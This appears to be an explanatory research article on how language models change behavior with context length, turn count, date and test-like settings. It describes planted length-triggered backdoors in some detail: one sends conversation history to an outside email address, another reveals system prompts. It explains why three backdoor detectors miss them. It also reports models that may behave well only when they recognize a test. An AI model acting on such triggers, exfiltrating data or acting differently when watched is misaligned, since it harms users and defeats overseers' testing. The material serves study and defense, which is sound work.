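# Triggers based on context length, time and conversation structure in AI behavior

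## What it means for behavior to depend on something other than the request

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained to continue text. A model's behavior depends mostly on what the user asks, but it can also depend on the circumstances of the request, such as how long the input is, how many exchanges came before, what date the instructions give, or whether the setting resembles a test. Researchers have deliberately trained models to respond to such circumstances, usually to show that this kind of hidden behavior is possible. They have also found it in ordinary models, where nobody intended it.

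Suppose a company tests a customer support chatbot on five thousand questions written by its engineers, asking each one in a fresh conversation and grading the answers. The model gets the refund policy right almost every time. A month after launch, a customer spends an hour chatting with it about a delayed order and, in the twentieth message, asks about refunds in exactly the words of one of the test questions. This time the model promises a refund that the policy rules out. The question was the same, but the input was longer, the conversation had gone on for more turns, an hour had passed, the model's own earlier replies were in view, and the exchange read like one with a real, frustrated customer.

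### What the model has in front of it

Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens equal about 75 words. The context is everything the model has before it when it writes its next reply, and the context window is the maximum size of the context, including that reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, for the company's current Claude models.

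A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and turn depth is the number of turns so far. The model keeps no memory between turns. Each time the user writes, the software sends the earlier conversation again with the new message at the end, so the twentieth reply in the support case also depends on the nineteen earlier exchanges.

To send a conversation to a model, the software converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens using a chat template, a fixed pattern of role labels and separators that marks who is speaking and where each message ends. The format varies between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models built on the same base model, one that uses bracketed markers around the user's messages and one that uses a label for each speaker. Users normally never see these markers, but a model can use them to track the turn number even though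 the input contains no explicit counter, since the twentieth turn comes with twenty user markers. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this by training models that behave normally for eight turns and change from the ninth.

Input length also affects a model's internal activity. A model needs a signal for each token's position because word order carries meaning, and that signal varies with the amount of text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) distinguished long inputs from short ones using only a model's internal activity, even in a model that nobody had tampered with. Anthropic also gives two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but no others, a running count of their remaining tokens in plain text.

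A model has no clock, so without a date in the system prompt or a timestamp in the messages, it can only guess the date from the text. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) explains that Claude's web and mobile apps use it to supply the current date, among other things.

Testers work in episodes, each a complete test run from the first message to the last reply that the tester scores. The support company ran five thousand single-turn episodes.

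### A definition

Let x be the request, z a feature of the situation other than the meaning of the request (length, turn depth, date or setting), and B the behavior of interest, here the promise of a refund against policy. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so B has a probability, written P(B | x, z), and does not simply happen or fail to happen. The feature z acts as a non-content trigger for B if changing z alone changes that probability:

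P(B | x, z₁) ≠ P(B | x, z₀), with x the same on both sides.

The size of the effect is the difference between the two probabilities, averaged over many requests. If the support model wrongly promises a refund in 2 of 1,000 runs at turn 1 and in 150 of 1,000 at turn 20, the nineteen extra turns have an effect of 14.8 percentage points. The company's tests gave it a precise estimate of the first rate. Running another five thousand one-turn episodes would make that estimate more precise but would not measure the second rate.

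The activation rate (security papers call it the "attack success rate") is the share of inputs meeting the condition that also produce the behavior. At turn 20 it is 15%. An activation rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some behaviors also occur in models that have no trigger. Wen and colleagues trained a model to give a fixed topic label to news articles of a certain length, and it did so on 96.88% of them. A clean model gave the same label 25% of the time, because some of the articles do belong under that topic. Only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to the trigger.

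Holding x fixed is hard in a conversation, because the last message is often only part of the request. A user who names a budget, turns down two options and then asks which one to buy has spread the request over several turns. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) had a model answer the final message of 180 conversations twice, once with the full conversation and once with the final message alone. In 44.7% of the pairs, after weighting the sample to match the larger pool it came from, a second model judged that the answers differed in a way that could change what the user did next. Many of these differences are presumably appropriate, because the user had said what they wanted in earlier turns. Some are probably due to chance, because only one answer was sampled in each condition.

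A figure like Tannenbaum's therefore measures dependence on history in general, which is much broader than dependence on a non-content trigger. For the definition to apply, x has to include every earlier statement that bears on the question. A fair comparison in the refund case would include the order date and the customer's complaint in both the short and long conversations, and vary only the rest.

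### Four explanations that look alike from outside

A change in behavior late in a conversation may come from text added to the input rather than from the model. Anthropic describes adding a reminder to the end of the user's message in long conversations to keep Claude following its instructions. If Claude becomes stricter at that point, the reminder might be the cause. The exact input is therefore the first thing to inspect. If it contains no such additions, four explanations remain.

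Someone may have deliberately trained the model to change its behavior when a certain condition is met. With a planted trigger like this, the trainer chooses both the condition and the behavior, so the behavior may have nothing to do with the request. If the training worked well, the behavior appears on nearly every input that meets the condition and on almost none of the others.

The model may instead have picked up an association from its training text. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with undisclosed security holes. Training on such code alone is known to make models give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After training on the mixture, the model gave such answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training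 data. But when a system prompt told a model trained on only 20% insecure code to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. The format resembled the code in the training data, though the researchers had not trained it as a trigger.

Commercial models have milder cases. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns in the training data, where a certain phrasing or layout happened to occur with a certain kind of reply. They traced several failures in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data, to particular patterns in that data.

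A third possibility is loss of ability. Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. In the support case, the refund policy sits in the system prompt, thousands of tokens before the question, and the model may have failed to use it. One way to check is to ask the model at turn 20 to quote the policy. If it quotes the policy correctly and still promises the refund, failure to find the text is an unlikely explanation.

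Lastly, the model may have behaved well in the tests because it inferred that they were tests. Researchers call this ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. The model could have recognized the test because it consisted of five thousand tidy questions with no history, unlike a real customer's hour of complaints about a parcel. Any feature of the input that suggests real use or a test is a deployment cue. A tester could check this explanation by varying the cues while keeping length and turn the same, for instance by adding a real customer's order numbers and typing errors to a one-turn question.

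The explanations predict different results for three checks:

| Explanation | Easy, unrelated question at the same point | Signs of a test added, all else equal | Same model trained without the suspect data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Correct answer, or the planted output | No change, unless the cue is part of the trigger | Behavior gone |
| Association from training text | Usually a correct answer | Change only if the signs resemble the training text | Behavior gone or much weaker |
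| Loss of ability | Errors here too, if the loss is general | Little change | Behavior remains |
| Inference that it is a test | Correct answer | Behavior shifts | Behavior probably remains |

Dubiński and colleagues ran a version of the first check. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. On a standard test of truthfulness without any mention of fish or the sea, it scored as well as the original model, so a general loss of ability could not account for the difference. (Fish is a matter of content, of course, so this is a neighbor of the non-content trigger and not an instance of it. The Python format is closer.)

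Planted triggers and accidental associations are the hardest pair to tell apart. Training produces both, and they differ in whether anyone intended them. Behavior that starts suddenly at a round number of turns, or output that serves a third party, would suggest intent but not prove it. The training data, or a comparison model trained without the suspect part of it, would provide better evidence, but a company that licenses its chatbot from a vendor will usually have neither.

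### Why length, turn and time are entangled

Suppose each of the customer's messages is 100 tokens long, each reply is 300, and each exchange takes three minutes. The conversation reaches 4,000 tokens and half an hour after 10 turns, and 8,000 tokens and an hour after 20. If errors rise over the conversation, plotting them against tokens, turns or minutes will give a curve of the same shape, and the analyst will attribute the rise to whichever quantity they happened to record.

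Researchers do not always separate the number of turns in a conversation from the amount of text in it. *Is Length Really a Liability?* defines conversation length as the number of turns, from 1 to 21 in steps of five, so any effect could come from the turns or from the text in them. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found that scores stayed largely stable as the number of turns rose. It treats the total duration of the user's speech as a more direct proxy for context length, because turns can be of any size.

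Unlike tokens and turn markers, elapsed time is not itself part of the model's input. The model receives the same text whether a customer replies at once or after lunch, unless the software adds timestamps or updates the date. An apparent effect of time must therefore come from something written in the context or from a quantity that grows with time, such as context length.

A longer context also contains more content, so a change in behavior that appears to depend on length may depend on the content instead. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid one statement, such as the secret code of a river, in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked a small model for the code. The model's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 when the other text was neutral. At the same lengths, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when the other text had the same format as the hidden statement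 and some of it gave a different code for the same river.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion by masking the filler, which hides it from the model but still counts its positions. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu repeated the masking and found that it lowered accuracy on the retrieval task by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. This is probably because masking leaves long gaps in the positions that do not occur in training. Liu's objection is convincing for retrieval, but the retrieval tests cover only one artificial task and small models of at most 3 billion parameters. Reasoning may well be different. In the same study, plain blank space lowered a small model's score on a general knowledge exam from 59.1% to 36.0%.

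A tester can vary context length, turn count and date separately. One very long message raises the length but leaves the conversation at turn 1, while a string of one-word exchanges raises the turn count and adds little length. Changing the date in the system prompt affects neither. Ordinary software also sometimes separates length from turn count. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature that summarizes a conversation once it nears a set number of tokens, so the length falls while the turns continue.

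Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effect of length from that of the model's own earlier replies. They replayed conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". In a subset of 264 conversations, final scores rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of each original reply, so the shorter history does not explain the improvement. The effect is modest, and over all 2,973 conversations the short replacement raised scores by only 0.027. Code-writing tests gave a similar result. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) joined the instructions of three turns into a single long prompt. Models did worse on it than on the original short prompt, but much better than when the instructions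 came turn by turn.

Possible causes are harder to separate in records of real use. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed chat logs from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the input also contained 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Those messages added tokens, turns and more of the user's distress together. The researchers adjusted for one of the factors, the number of earlier replies that already showed the behavior in question. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points more delusional behavior, but the logs provide no way to attribute that increase to length or to turn depth.

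## Planted behavior that starts at a chosen input length

In records of real conversations, length grows along with everything else, so it is hard to say which quantity changed the behavior. A planted trigger avoids that difficulty, because the researcher picks the quantity. Wen and colleagues picked the length of the input. In *MetaBackdoor* they trained small open models to misbehave on texts of a chosen length that contained no unusual word or phrase, and then tested which internal signal the models had come to rely on. (A backdoor is the security term for a planted trigger together with the behavior it sets off.)

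### Why a model has information about length

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, relies on an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for every token it may draw on. Tokens whose keys match the query more closely contribute more. The comparison ignores the tokens' positions, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would produce the same scores between the same words. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, therefore added a positional encoding to each token, a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's place in the sequence.

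A common method today is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). It treats each query and key as a set of two-dimensional arrows and turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one such pair of arrows, with the query at position m, the key at position n and a turning speed θ, the match is

score(m, n) = |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ),

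where φ is the angle between the arrows before any turning. Only the difference m − n appears in the formula. Moving both tokens 40 places along changes nothing, while doubling every position number doubles every difference.

The arrows turn at different speeds. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers found that the model Gemma 7B uses the fastest arrows to build attention patterns that depend on position. Overall, the model uses the slowest arrows more, and the researchers suspect that these carry meaning.

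A model can detect the length of an input from relative distances because it predicts the start of its reply from the last token. In an input of L tokens, the first token is L − 1 places before the last. A distance of 89 therefore occurs in a 90-token input but not in a 40-token one, where the largest distance is 39. Training can make a behavior depend on whether these longer distances are present.

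A model would have some information about length even without a positional encoding. Text-generating models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so a late token has more to draw on than an early one. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no encoding. The largest had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same design with a learned encoding. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict each token's position from the model's internal activity. It did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with the encoding. In a model that fills in blanks and has no causal mask, leaving out the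 encoding raised perplexity from about 4 to 147.

Ordinary models also carry information about the length of their own replies. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) estimated the total length of a reply from the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language datasets, their error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a purely statistical estimate. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found, as early as the second layer, a strong correlate of how far a reply had progressed. A trigger based on input length therefore uses a kind of information that models already have.

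### Three conditions and their activation rates

Wen and colleagues write L for the input length in tokens and τ (tau) for the chosen length. They tested three kinds of condition:

| Condition | The behavior should appear when | How an input comes to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | L ≥ τ | Any text or conversation that grows long enough |
| Band | τ₁ ≤ L ≤ τ₂ | A text that falls within the range, or a conversation passing through it |
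| Exact | L = τ | Usually someone adjusting the text to fit, otherwise chance |

The main experiments used four open models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B. The models sorted news articles by topic, and the planted behavior was to answer "World" whatever the article was about. Activation rates were above 96% for every model in all three conditions. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini reached 100% in all three, while Gemma reached 96.88% for an exact length and 99.49% for a threshold. The clean model's rate was 25%, so the trigger accounts for roughly 70 to 75 percentage points of these rates.

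On articles outside the trigger condition, Gemma's accuracy was 91.01% with an exact trigger, against 91.68% for the clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering. The results held for Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and for two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (99.56%) and a general knowledge exam (99.92%). On the exam, however, the tampered model's accuracy fell by about 5.6 points, which a buyer could notice only by comparing it with a clean version of the same model.

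Correctly labeled training examples that met the length condition weakened the effect. With 100 such articles in the training data, activation fell to 78.12% for an exact length and 86.71% for a band, but only to 94.90% for a threshold. A large, varied training set might therefore contain enough counterexamples to weaken an exact-length trigger by chance. A threshold is harder to weaken, and ordinary users are also most likely to meet it by accident.

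Later training on another task did not remove planted behavior either. The researchers took a coding model with a different planted behavior, revealing its system prompt on long inputs, and trained it further to sort news. It then sorted news about as well as a clean model given the same training (91.55% against 91.68%), but it still revealed its system prompt in about 40% of cases when the input was long enough.

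### A blurred boundary

The formula for a threshold trigger is a sharp step, with no activation at τ − 1 tokens and full activation at τ. The trained models behaved less sharply. When the trigger was an exact length, inputs one token longer or shorter than that length sometimes also set off the behavior.

In the system prompt experiment, the behavior set in gradually around the 64-token threshold. The model revealed its instructions in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 95% at 66 and 100% at 67. The instructions in this test were new to the model, so it was copying them from its context rather than reciting them from training. It also copied random strings of characters, though less reliably.

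Wen and colleagues attribute the blur to the geometry of RoPE. Position numbers go up in whole steps, but the angles for neighboring positions are close together, so the internal activity for 63 tokens resembles that for 64. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an untampered commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break lines in text of a fixed width, the model has to keep count of the characters in a line, and it represents that count along a smooth curve. Characters in a line are not tokens in an input, but if models generally represent counts this way, one would expect blurred boundaries.

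The imprecise threshold helps testers a little, because an input a few tokens short of it can sometimes expose the behavior. But a tester would notice a 15% rate only by repeating the input enough times.

### Which signal sets the behavior off

Longer inputs have higher position numbers, greater distances between tokens and more tokens to attend to. Wen and colleagues separated the effects of these differences with three tests on a Gemma-3-4B model that had a threshold of 90 tokens.

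They began with articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold, and changed only the position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every number had no effect. The model still answered "World" for 24.2% of the articles, about as often as a clean model would. This is expected with RoPE, because an equal shift leaves every difference m − n unchanged. The result rules out high position numbers alone as the trigger.

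Next they multiplied the position numbers, which stretches the distances between tokens. The model answered "World" for 81.7% of the same short articles when every distance was doubled and for 100% when it was tripled, the same rate as for articles that actually had 95 tokens or more. The number of tokens had not changed, so the trigger cannot have been the token count that a model can derive from the causal mask, as in the experiments of Haviv and colleagues.

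The size of the effect can be checked roughly against the threshold. The largest distance in a 90-token article is 89. Doubling a 46-token article gives it a largest distance of 90, so about half the lengths between 30 and 60 should cross the threshold when doubled. If the articles were spread evenly over that range and those still below the threshold kept their usual rate of 24.2%, the overall rate would be about 61%. The observed rate of 81.7% is higher, perhaps because the boundary is blurred or the sample contained more of the longer articles. Tripling should move nearly every article past the threshold, and it did.

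The stretching results lack a control in which a clean model's distances are stretched in the same way. Stretched positions leave gaps that do not occur in normal text, and Liu's masking experiments suggest that such gaps can damage performance on their own. A model disrupted by these gaps might default to one label. This seems unlikely to explain a rate of exactly 100% on the planted label, but the control would show whether it does.

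To test the effect of physical length, the researchers added 50 dummy tokens before or after a 50-token article and masked them, so the model received 100 tokens but could attend only to the real 50. The rate was 26.7% with or without padding, compared with 100% for real 100-token articles. This fits the stretching result, because padding at either end leaves the distances among the real tokens unchanged.

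Lastly, they tested how well length information survives through the network by training a probe at each layer to tell inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65, using 100 of each. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability of ranking a random long input above a random short one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the clean model, length was easy to read in the early layers, but the signal later weakened, with AUC falling to 0.90 by layer 34. In the tampered model, AUC stayed at 1.0 through the final layer. This is unusual because Haviv and colleagues had found that ordinary models lose much of their position information in the last layers. But 0.90 is still high, so finding length information in a model's last layer would not be evidence of tampering without a clean model for comparison.

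### A conversation that reaches the threshold on its own

In the article tests, someone had to supply a text of the right length, but a conversation can reach that length on its own. The researchers therefore planted a threshold behavior in a model that could call software tools, and simulated a user having a normal conversation with it. The planted behavior was a request to an email tool to send the conversation history to an outside address.

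| Conversation length | Trials | Produced the email request | Request contained the real history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The victim triggers a length-based backdoor simply by continuing to talk, without typing anything unusual, whereas a backdoor that waits for a secret word requires someone to put that word into the input.

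The figures for long conversations are rough, because with 32 trials an observed rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched the real history, so a request with later errors would still have passed. They also measured only whether the model wrote the request. Whether an email goes out depends on the surrounding software, which may ask the user for confirmation or block unknown addresses. Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and do not claim that the method would steal data reliably.

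Conversation length and turn number rise together in this test, so the table alone would not show which one mattered. The experiments on single articles make length the better explanation, because the turn number in them was always one. A trigger can also depend on the turn number, as in the models Lu and colleagues trained.

### Why three existing detectors missed it

Most backdoor defenses look for odd text or for an output that the model is unusually likely to produce. Wen and colleagues tested three of these defenses on length triggers.

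ONION removes suspicious words from the input before the model receives it. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes how the method scores each word. A language model computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀, and the perplexity with word i left out, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is p₀ − pᵢ. A meaningless string in the middle of a news article gets a high score because removing it lowers the perplexity sharply. A length trigger consists of ordinary words, so ONION has no particular word to remove. At its most aggressive setting, ONION lowered the activation rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because deleting words had cut the average input from 100 tokens to 89.9. Deleting words at random would presumably have had a similar effect.

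BAIT searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues observed that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given its first word after almost any prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the same continuation follows across different prompts. In tests on 153 models, covering six types of attack, it distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for rival methods.

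On the models with a 90-token threshold, BAIT either stopped without finding a meaningful output or returned an unrelated string, probably because the planted output was a topic label. A one-word label has no further words to complete, and it is a normal answer for a model that sorts news. A model that reveals its system prompt would pose a different problem, because most of the output changes with every prompt. Shen and colleagues designed BAIT mainly for backdoors that always produce the same text.

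STRIP gave the most interesting result, because it did raise an alarm. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed it for image classifiers. They superimpose other pictures on the input and watch whether the classification changes. A handwritten 8 blended with other digits gets various labels. But if it carries a small square that a tampered classifier associates with 7, the answer stays 7 whatever is laid over it. The measure of variety is entropy,

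H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. It is zero when the answer is always the same, so low entropy suggests a trigger.

For text, Wen and colleagues mixed each input with 15 different clean passages and measured the entropy of the first token of the answer. Each passage added about 60 tokens. The third column below gives the resulting lengths, which for this model have to be compared with a threshold of 90:

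| Original length | Entropy, clean model | Approximate length after mixing | Entropy, tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 85–94 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 95–104 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 105–114 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 0.84 | 115–124 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 125–130 | 0.01 |

Every original input was below the length threshold, so none would have set off the behavior, but STRIP's mixing made them long enough to do so. STRIP therefore exposed the model by accident, and it wrongly flagged harmless inputs as carrying a trigger. It did not flag the shortest inputs, because mixing brought them only to around the threshold.

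STRIP lengthens the messages it tests, which would hide a trigger that depends on an exact length. If the behavior appears only at exactly 64 tokens and a user sends a 64-token message, STRIP would test versions of about 124 tokens. The model would answer them normally, and STRIP would pass the message as clean.

A length trigger can still be detected. Wen and colleagues propose writing versions of the same request at different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in the answers. This takes more work the more lengths it covers, and it can also fail if length is only half of the condition. The researchers built one model that misbehaved only when the input was long enough and also began with the string "cf". Neither varying the length alone nor trying the string on short inputs would reveal that model's misbehavior.

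### Small models and short thresholds

All the evidence comes from open models of at most 12 billion parameters, in which the researchers planted the behavior themselves. They did not test any commercial system. Activation stayed near 100% as Gemma model size increased, so there is no sign that size protects against such a trigger, but even the largest Gemma model tested is small by current standards.

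The short thresholds limit the findings more. They ranged from tens to several hundred tokens, while current context windows hold up to a million. In the support chatbot example, with messages of 100 tokens and replies of 300, the input reaches 900 tokens by the customer's third message. A 600-word system prompt alone would exceed 700 tokens. A trigger with such a low threshold would therefore activate in almost every real conversation, and probably in the company's own tests too.

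To stay hidden during testing, a trigger would need a threshold longer than the tests, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens. It is unknown whether models can learn such a threshold as precisely as a shorter one. When Haviv and colleagues probed their model without positional encoding, the estimates of position became less exact further into the text, even within a few hundred tokens. If something similar holds for RoPE models at much greater lengths, a trigger that fires at exactly 50,000 tokens would be hard to plant. A threshold needs less precision because the model only has to distinguish long inputs from short ones. Someone who wanted the behavior to begin late in a conversation would care little if the boundary were blurred over a thousand tokens.

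## How ordinary models change as their context fills

A model's behavior can depend on context length even if nobody planted a trigger. Wen and colleagues trained small models to change behavior at 64 or 90 tokens, whereas ordinary models mostly change after tens of thousands. As the input grows, some refuse more requests and others refuse fewer. One commercial model rushed to finish its work when its context window seemed nearly full. Most of the evidence comes from long documents and long tasks, so it doesn't cover the separate effect of a user who persists over many turns.

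### Refusals that rise in one model and fall in another

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools, such as a web search or an email program. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks such as fraud and disinformation, and on harmless tasks of the same kind. The tools were simulated. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which names the first tool to call and spells out the steps, so that difficulty would not obscure the effect of length. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the topic, or descriptions of other tasks.

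With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
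| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable to 10,000 tokens, untested beyond |

The range for Grok reflects a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes a rate half the original. Refusals fell substantially on either figure, but Grok did not complete more harmful tasks as a result. Its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so much of the time it neither refused nor completed the task.

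GPT-4.1-nano refused eight times as often with a longer context, but it was also failing at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less often than with 200,000 and performed even worse. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok were losing the ability to do the tasks, but a tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that length makes Grok dangerous and GPT-4.1-nano safe.

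The researchers summarize the loss as more than 50% by 100,000 tokens for models with context windows of one to two million tokens. That describes Grok well, but GPT-4.1-nano declined more gradually, and its score on harmless tasks had halved by 200,000 tokens.

The position and content of the padding mattered as well as its length. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task than when the same amount came after it. Padding after the task separates the instructions from the point where the model starts to act on them, and the researchers suggest that models handle such large gaps badly because these gaps are rare in training. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks, which compete with the real task for the model's attention. Liu found the same contrast between neutral and competing text in a retrieval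 task.

A few refusals came late, after the agent had called at least one tool. These made up a larger share of refusals as the input grew, especially for Grok. A late refusal counts as a refusal in the statistics, but by then the agent may already have run a harmful search.

Three of the four models ran through an intermediary service that may apply its own safety filters, so some of the refusals may not come from the models. All four also date from 2025, so their exact rates are unlikely to hold for current models.

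### Declining to answer a harmless question

A model can also refuse in a milder sense, by declining to answer an ordinary question. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured this with an invented reference book about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could know from training. Eliav gave five models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the book, then asked them for facts that were in the text, asked for facts that were not, and asked them to confirm false statements. One of the false statements was that a star was 500 thousand kilometers wide, when the book gave 412 thousand.

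A model can respond to a false statement by correcting it, agreeing with it or declining to answer. Agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, stayed rare at every length and never exceeded 8.3% for any model, length and text format. Declining to answer became much more common:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
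| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

Each length had its own set of 20 false statements, so a few unusually hard ones could have caused part of the rise. To check, Eliav also asked a fixed set of 20 questions at every length and still found the rise.

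At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to judge 70.4% of the false statements. A general failure to retrieve information is an unlikely explanation, because at that length every model in the study, including Haiku, answered at least 98% of the direct questions about the book correctly. The comparison is not exact, since judging a statement is a slightly different task from answering a direct question.

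By 128,000 tokens Haiku's retrieval had also weakened, and the layout of the text made a large difference. The model answered 82% to 87% of direct questions correctly when the book was formatted with headings, as prose or in tables, but only 38.3% when it was plain text without markup. Length alone cannot explain the drop, because the plain version was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the tables.

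Eliav attributes the rise in non-answers to each model approaching its own context limit, but the results fit that explanation only loosely. Haiku was declining most of the questions when about a third of its 200,000-token window was full, while Gemini declined a quarter of them when about half of its million-token window was full.

The cause is also unclear. Developers may have trained models to avoid confident errors, which would make them decline by default when unsure. Or the network's design may make information harder to use near the context limit, regardless of training. Eliav proposes testing a model on the same questions before and after this training, but has not done so. If the model declined less often before the training, the training would be the more likely cause.

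### Whether length itself weakens refusal

A model can only refuse a harmful request that it recognizes. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) made 100 harmful requests harder to recognize by breaking them into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the fragments through the text of a book and asked 15 models to describe the complete procedure "based on the inserted facts". The test uses a hostile user, but nobody trained the models to respond to length, so any dependence on it is unplanned.

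In the simplest version, the model had to join two fragments. In another, it had to follow a chain of three, and in the hardest, it had to infer a missing idea that linked four. As a control, the researchers inserted the whole request in one piece. A second model scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the answer fully delivered what the harmful request asked for. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5.

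The table gives the safety ratio, averaged over the three fragmented versions except in the second row:

| | Fragments alone | In 16,000 tokens | In 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| All 15 models, request in one piece | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
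| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |

Splitting the request into fragments lowered the average far more than lengthening the text did. Even with no book around the fragments, the average fell from 100% to 55%.

The drop from 55% to 42% does not clearly show an effect of length. Nearly all of it occurred between the fragments alone and the 16,000-token text, a step that also separated the fragments and surrounded them with a story. The step from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens is a cleaner test because it only added more of the same kind of text. The average fell by one point over that step, so there is little sign of a general effect of length beyond 16,000 tokens. Refusal did keep weakening in some models, including GPT-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 recovered part of its loss.

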